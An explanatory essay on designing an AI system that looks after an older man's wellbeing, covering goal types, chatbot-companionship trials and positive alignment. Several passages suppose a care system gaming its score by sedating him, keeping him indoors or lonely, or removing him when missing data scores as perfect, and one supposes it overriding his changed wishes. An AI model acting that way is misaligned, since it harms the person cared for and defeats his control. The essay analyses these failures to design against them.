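A care system also has to regulate levels other than its own. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* gave each agent in a pair an energy level. In one version, an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and depended on its partner for food, and the episode ended if either agent's energy fell below −1. Agents learned to feed their partner when the partner's shortage also affected their own internal state, but not when they could only observe the shortage.

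## Designing a system that looks after a person's wellbeing

A care system may need a different kind of goal from the man it looks after, so a designer can't always copy his goals into it directly. His wish to learn Italian is a positive goal, but he has to do the learning himself. The system helps mostly by keeping his Tuesday and Thursday evenings free, for instance by asking the boiler technician to come in the morning. He already has those evenings free, so the system's task is protective. Conversely, his goal of staying warm is protective, but when the old boiler wears out, the system has the positive task of getting a new one installed before winter.

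| The man's goal | A protective task for the system | A positive task for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Learn Italian (positive) | keep two evenings a week free | find him a class |
| Stay warm (protective) | keep the rooms at 20 to 22 degrees | have a new boiler installed |

A task matters only as long as the man has the purpose it serves. If he gives up Italian, he no longer needs the free evenings. What the program has to do depends on the task. It has to keep checking his calendar to keep his evenings free, but it can stop looking for a class once he has enrolled.

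Giving a system his exact goal can also defeat it. A system with the goal "he can order dinner in Italian" could give him an earpiece that tells him what to say. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a measure called *scaffolded success* that rules this out. An agent scores well by helping someone finish a task while building that person's skills to do it alone later. For Italian, the system could count the hints he needs in a ten-minute conversation. A fall from 20 hints in March to 5 in June, which the earpiece would not produce, would show that he is learning.

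### What a purely protective system does

Suppose the designer gives the system only protective goals and scores it by how rarely something goes wrong. A nightly sleeping pill would bring the man's tracked sleep to 7.5 hours. Keeping him indoors would prevent falls on the ice, and turning visitors away would prevent colds, quarrels and late nights. He would be safe but have almost nothing to do. The score would not fall, because a missed evening at the café doesn't count as something going wrong.

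Philosophers have argued about the extreme version of this problem. Karl Popper proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would make it the ruler's duty. The same reasoning implies that killing one person painlessly would benefit him, because it would spare him all future toothache and illness.

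One reply is that the ruler would violate Popper's two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Smart anticipated this and argued that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen once the weapon has been used. If the two principles are instead independent of the duty to reduce suffering, they conflict with it, and someone who took that duty seriously would override them. This is a serious problem for a moral theory that is supposed to rest on one principle, but less serious for an engineer, who can add a rule against killing without deriving it from anything.

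Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, replied in a later chapter, also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, that charity should keep us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who traces this argument against negative utilitarianism back to Ingemar Hedenius in 1955, defends the theory on the grounds that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would approve of killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. Similarly, a care system that maximised the happiness of whoever lived in the flat could succeed by replacing the tenant with a happier one.

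Whether Smart's objection applies to a protective goal depends on how the designer writes it. An empty flat satisfies "there is no night in this flat with less than 7 hours' sleep", but it violates "this man sleeps at least 7 hours every night". If the goal is a squared penalty for deviating from 7.5 hours, it matters how the program scores missing readings. If it treats a night without data as 0 hours of sleep, each night the man is absent adds a penalty of 7.5², or 56.25. If it treats that night as having no deviation, his absence gets a perfect score, which gives the system an incentive to remove him, just as penalties create an incentive to end an episode early. Writing the goal so that his absence counts as a failure protects him from removal but not from sleeping pills, because a sedated man also sleeps for 7.5 hours.

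### What a purely positive system does

A system whose only goal was to teach him Italian would fail differently. It would run lessons past midnight and silence the phone when his daughter called. He might learn quickly for a few weeks while he slept badly, skipped meals and lost touch with her, and none of this would lower the system's score until it slowed his learning.

Positive goals are also hard to measure, so developers often use engagement as a substitute, such as minutes of conversation or how much users like the answers. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that what people prefer can differ from what is good for them. Users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a longer conversation to a useful one. The man talks to the system most when nobody visits, so a system that earned a point for every minute of conversation would score highest if he stayed lonely.

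### Trials of chatbots as company

When a person is lonely, an evening chat with the system is maintenance, while helping them find people to see would remove the stressor. Researchers have tested whether such chats relieve loneliness and whether they lead people to spend less time with others.

Talking to a chatbot seems to make people less lonely that day. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to one every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also clearly less lonely than a control group. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it may have left out those who liked the chatbot least.

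Trials over several weeks have been less encouraging. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia press release, describes a randomised trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), discussing what appears to be the same trial, cautions that the human pairs had first met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word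 games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After one week and after two, the chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with other people, which could be a benefit or a sign that something was missing.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This result is easy to misread as showing that longer use caused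 the harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot.

But the participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led people to talk for longer, rather than longer conversations making them lonelier. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. The preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, also concern types of chatbot and conversation, not amounts of use. Across the whole trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, there was no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

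The random assignment is more informative, although the differences were small. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. Both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text. Even these comparisons need care, because the analysis adjusts for daily use, which the assigned version affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If a voice affects people partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes that part of its effect.

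In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In a second, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later, which gave the researchers a comparison group of people who had barely used the chatbot.

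| Measure (0 to 100) | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with a relationship-avoiding one |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful people found it | no detectable difference |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6 points higher |

With both kinds of chatbot, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as *wanting* something more while *liking* it less, which also happens in addiction. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health after four weeks. So if the care system measured its success by how much the man would miss it, its score could rise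 without him getting any better.

Conversations with an AI can also change whom people turn to next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In the 28-day study of 981 people, preferences shifted away from humans when the conversations were personal. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower wellbeing through less contact with people, though its participants were not assigned to use one.

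Apps designed to improve wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports gains for students who used one over a semester, but it compared them with a waiting-list group, so some of the gain may have come from taking part in any activity. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term relief from depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less. The paper also cites a second meta-analysis, which found fewer symptoms but no improvement in overall wellbeing, a result consistent with the two-continua model.

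Most of these participants were students or adults of working age, and the man is neither. Still, the trials suggest that conversations with the system should not count towards his company variable. Otherwise the system could meet the setpoint by itself and would have no reason to call his daughter.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to love humanity, be curious and be warm. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. The *Model Spec* also says models should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Claude's constitution says that Claude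 can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, which is why an instruction to be warm needs one about relationships beside it. But neither company's document defines how much reliance is too much. A chatbot also usually has access only to its own conversations, so it can't determine whether the user has met anyone that week, whereas the care system can because it has data on who has come to the door.

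### Positive alignment and the worry about paternalism

Laukkonen and colleagues argue in a position paper of May 2026 that avoiding harm sets only a minimum standard for an AI system, which can keep every safety rule and still do a person little good. In the flat, such a system would prevent every problem but never mention the Italian class. They want developers to keep the safety rules and add flourishing as a second target. They also expect this target to prevent subtle failures such as flattery, which developers now correct one at a time. They base this expectation largely on an analogy with positive psychology and report no experiment that tests it.

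The picture of valleys and hills comes from the theory of dynamical systems, in which an *attractor* is a state that a system returns to after a small push. A room with a good thermostat set to 21 degrees has an attractor at that temperature, so keeping the man warm is a valley, like learning Italian. A rule that the rooms must never fall below 16 degrees is a hill. The picture is useful because it shows that a protective goal needs a target as well as a prohibition. At 17 degrees the man is cold, but the rule doesn't require the system to turn up the heating.

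The paper proposes changes at every stage of building a model. Developers would add examples of supportive conversation to the training data instead of only removing toxic ones, and reward qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately. They would follow users over long periods to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. Because such studies are slow, they would also track signs that appear sooner, such as whether users feel more capable and more in charge of their lives. They would design the assistant's memory to rank a person's long-term projects above impulsive requests.

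This last proposal shows how easily support becomes paternalism. Suppose the man tells the system in April to turn off the television at eleven. One Saturday in May, he asks to keep it on until the end of a film. A system whose memory gives priority to long-term projects would turn it off anyway, but nothing about Saturday's request shows that it is impulsive, and he may have thought about it all day.

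Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a person authorises the system to hold them to their own higher goals, from imposition, in which somebody else defines those goals. He gave consent in the April instruction, but that doesn't determine what the system should do when he changes his mind. A reasonable default is to remind him once, do as he says, and ask the next day whether the rule still suits him. This makes the guidance weak when he is being impulsive. If he wants something stronger, he can ask for a ten-minute wait before the television comes back on.

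They also worry about who writes the goals. They argue that a central authority can set safety rules but can't define the good life for everyone without becoming paternalistic or authoritarian. They propose a market in which organisations offer different sets of values to run on top of the same model. The man might choose one from a charity for older people and replace it if the system nagged him. This lets him leave a system that is steering him, but only if he can tell that it is.

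### Limits on how often the system acts

Setpoints don't catch nagging, because no single reminder does any harm. *Hormetic alignment* deals with it by limiting how often a system repeats an action, on the principle of hormesis. Suppose *n* reminders a day to practise Italian are worth 4*n* − *n*² to the man, because each one helps but they annoy him more as they add up. One reminder is worth 3, two are worth 4 in total, three are worth 3 and four are worth nothing. The best number, here two, is the *hormetic apex*. Beyond the *hormetic limit*, here four, the reminders do more harm than good.

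*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) calculates such curves with equations that pharmacologists use for drug doses. The equations model how opponent processes build up with repetition. The paper's example is an AI that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. For steady demand, the apex is 0.015 paperclips a minute, or roughly one an hour, and the limit is 0.025 a minute. For a sudden rush of work, the apex is a batch of 5 and the limit is 12.

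Henry and colleagues present this as a way to prevent an AI from making paperclips forever. But they chose the model's parameters so that the apex would match the number the office needed, so someone has to know the right amount before the model can produce it. For an unfamiliar action, the system would estimate the parameters from similar actions in a database, or ask a person if there were none. Henry and colleagues accept that the estimates may be poor for actions unlike any in the database, and that there is little data on how quickly emotional reactions fade.

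Limiting how often the system may act is still useful for things it does to the man, such as reminding him, suggesting outings and starting conversations. It is unsuitable for the heating, because a limit on how often the radiator may come on would harm him in the coldest week of the year, when he needs heating most.

### The care system, variable by variable

The table shows one possible design. The setpoints for sleep and warmth are the ones used throughout, and the others are examples of what he might choose.

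| Variable | His goal | The system's main tasks | Setpoint | Measurement | Stressors he has chosen to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | protective | keep nights quiet, have the boiler repaired | 7.5 hours | tracker, and asking whether he feels rested | late evenings with friends |
| Warmth | protective | heat the rooms, replace the boiler in time | 20 to 22 degrees, never below 16 | thermometers | an hour with the window open |
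| Company | protective | arrange visits and lifts | three to five meetings a week | meetings with people, and asking him | his grandson's noisy visits |
| Mobility | protective | lead exercises, put grit on the path | 9 out of 10 | whether he climbs the stairs without resting | the stairs |
| Italian | positive | find a class, keep two evenings free | none | hints needed in a conversation | embarrassment in class |

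The man sets every number, and the system may suggest changes but must not make them. His changes to the comfortable range take effect at once. The floor of 16 degrees is there for his safety, so he and his doctor agree on it, and a request to lower it takes effect only if he repeats it the next day. If a fever leaves him too confused to decide, the last settings stay in force unless a person he has named in advance changes them.

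Any sensor can give good readings when things are bad. The tracker can't distinguish natural sleep from sedation, and a thermometer next to the radiator reads 21 degrees in a cold room. His answers to questions can mislead too, because he may say he is fine to be polite. Using both sensors and questions makes an error in either easier to notice. If the tracker shows 7.5 hours of sleep and he reports being exhausted, somebody should find out why.

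A stressor goes on the list of things to keep when he declines an offer to remove it. If the system suggests a stairlift and he says the stairs keep him fit, it records the answer and doesn't ask again unless something changes, such as a fall. He never chose the banging boiler, so it isn't on the list. Embarrassment in class is on the list because it comes with the practice, even though he doesn't enjoy it.

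### When the goals conflict

Floors should limit what the system does and suggests, not what the man does. Suppose a Thursday dinner with his Italian class would leave him only 6.5 hours of sleep. With a floor of 7 hours, the system would not propose the dinner. If he decides to go, it should protect what it can by keeping Friday morning quiet and moving any eight o'clock appointment. It should mention his sleep only if it has not recovered within three nights.

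The boiler presents a different kind of conflict because the system itself has to choose. At two in the morning, during a frost, the boiler has started banging. He is using only the bedroom, which has a small electric heater.

| Option | Bedroom temperature | Expected sleep | Below the floor of 16 degrees? | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the boiler on | 21 | 6 hours | no | 2.25 |
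| Switch it off | 14 | 7.5 hours | yes | ruled out |
| Switch it off and use the heater | 20 | 7.5 hours | no | 0 |

The system first discards the option that would let the temperature fall below the 16-degree floor, then compares the other two and uses the heater. Without a heater, it would leave the boiler on and let him lose some sleep, because that is less dangerous than a freezing night. In both cases it calls the technician in the morning. If a power cut meant that no option could keep the temperature above 16 degrees, it would choose the warmest one and phone the people on his list.

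Sleep and company can conflict too. At midnight he can't sleep and asks the system to talk to him. Nobody else is awake, and the trials are no reason to refuse him on a single night, since chatbots seem to bring short-term relief. The limit on conversations applies only to those the system starts, so it answers. The next day it offers to ring his daughter.

The hardest conflict is between his need for company and his authority over the setpoint. Suppose he sees nobody for a month, and each week he tells the system that he has had all the company he wants. He may be content, or he may be depressed and withdrawing, and the system can't determine which from its sensors. It can ask whether it may tell his daughter. If he says no, obeying him may leave a depressed man alone, but ringing her anyway takes away his control over who knows about his life. The designer should ask him, while he is well,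 whether the system should ring her in that situation, and build his answer into the system.
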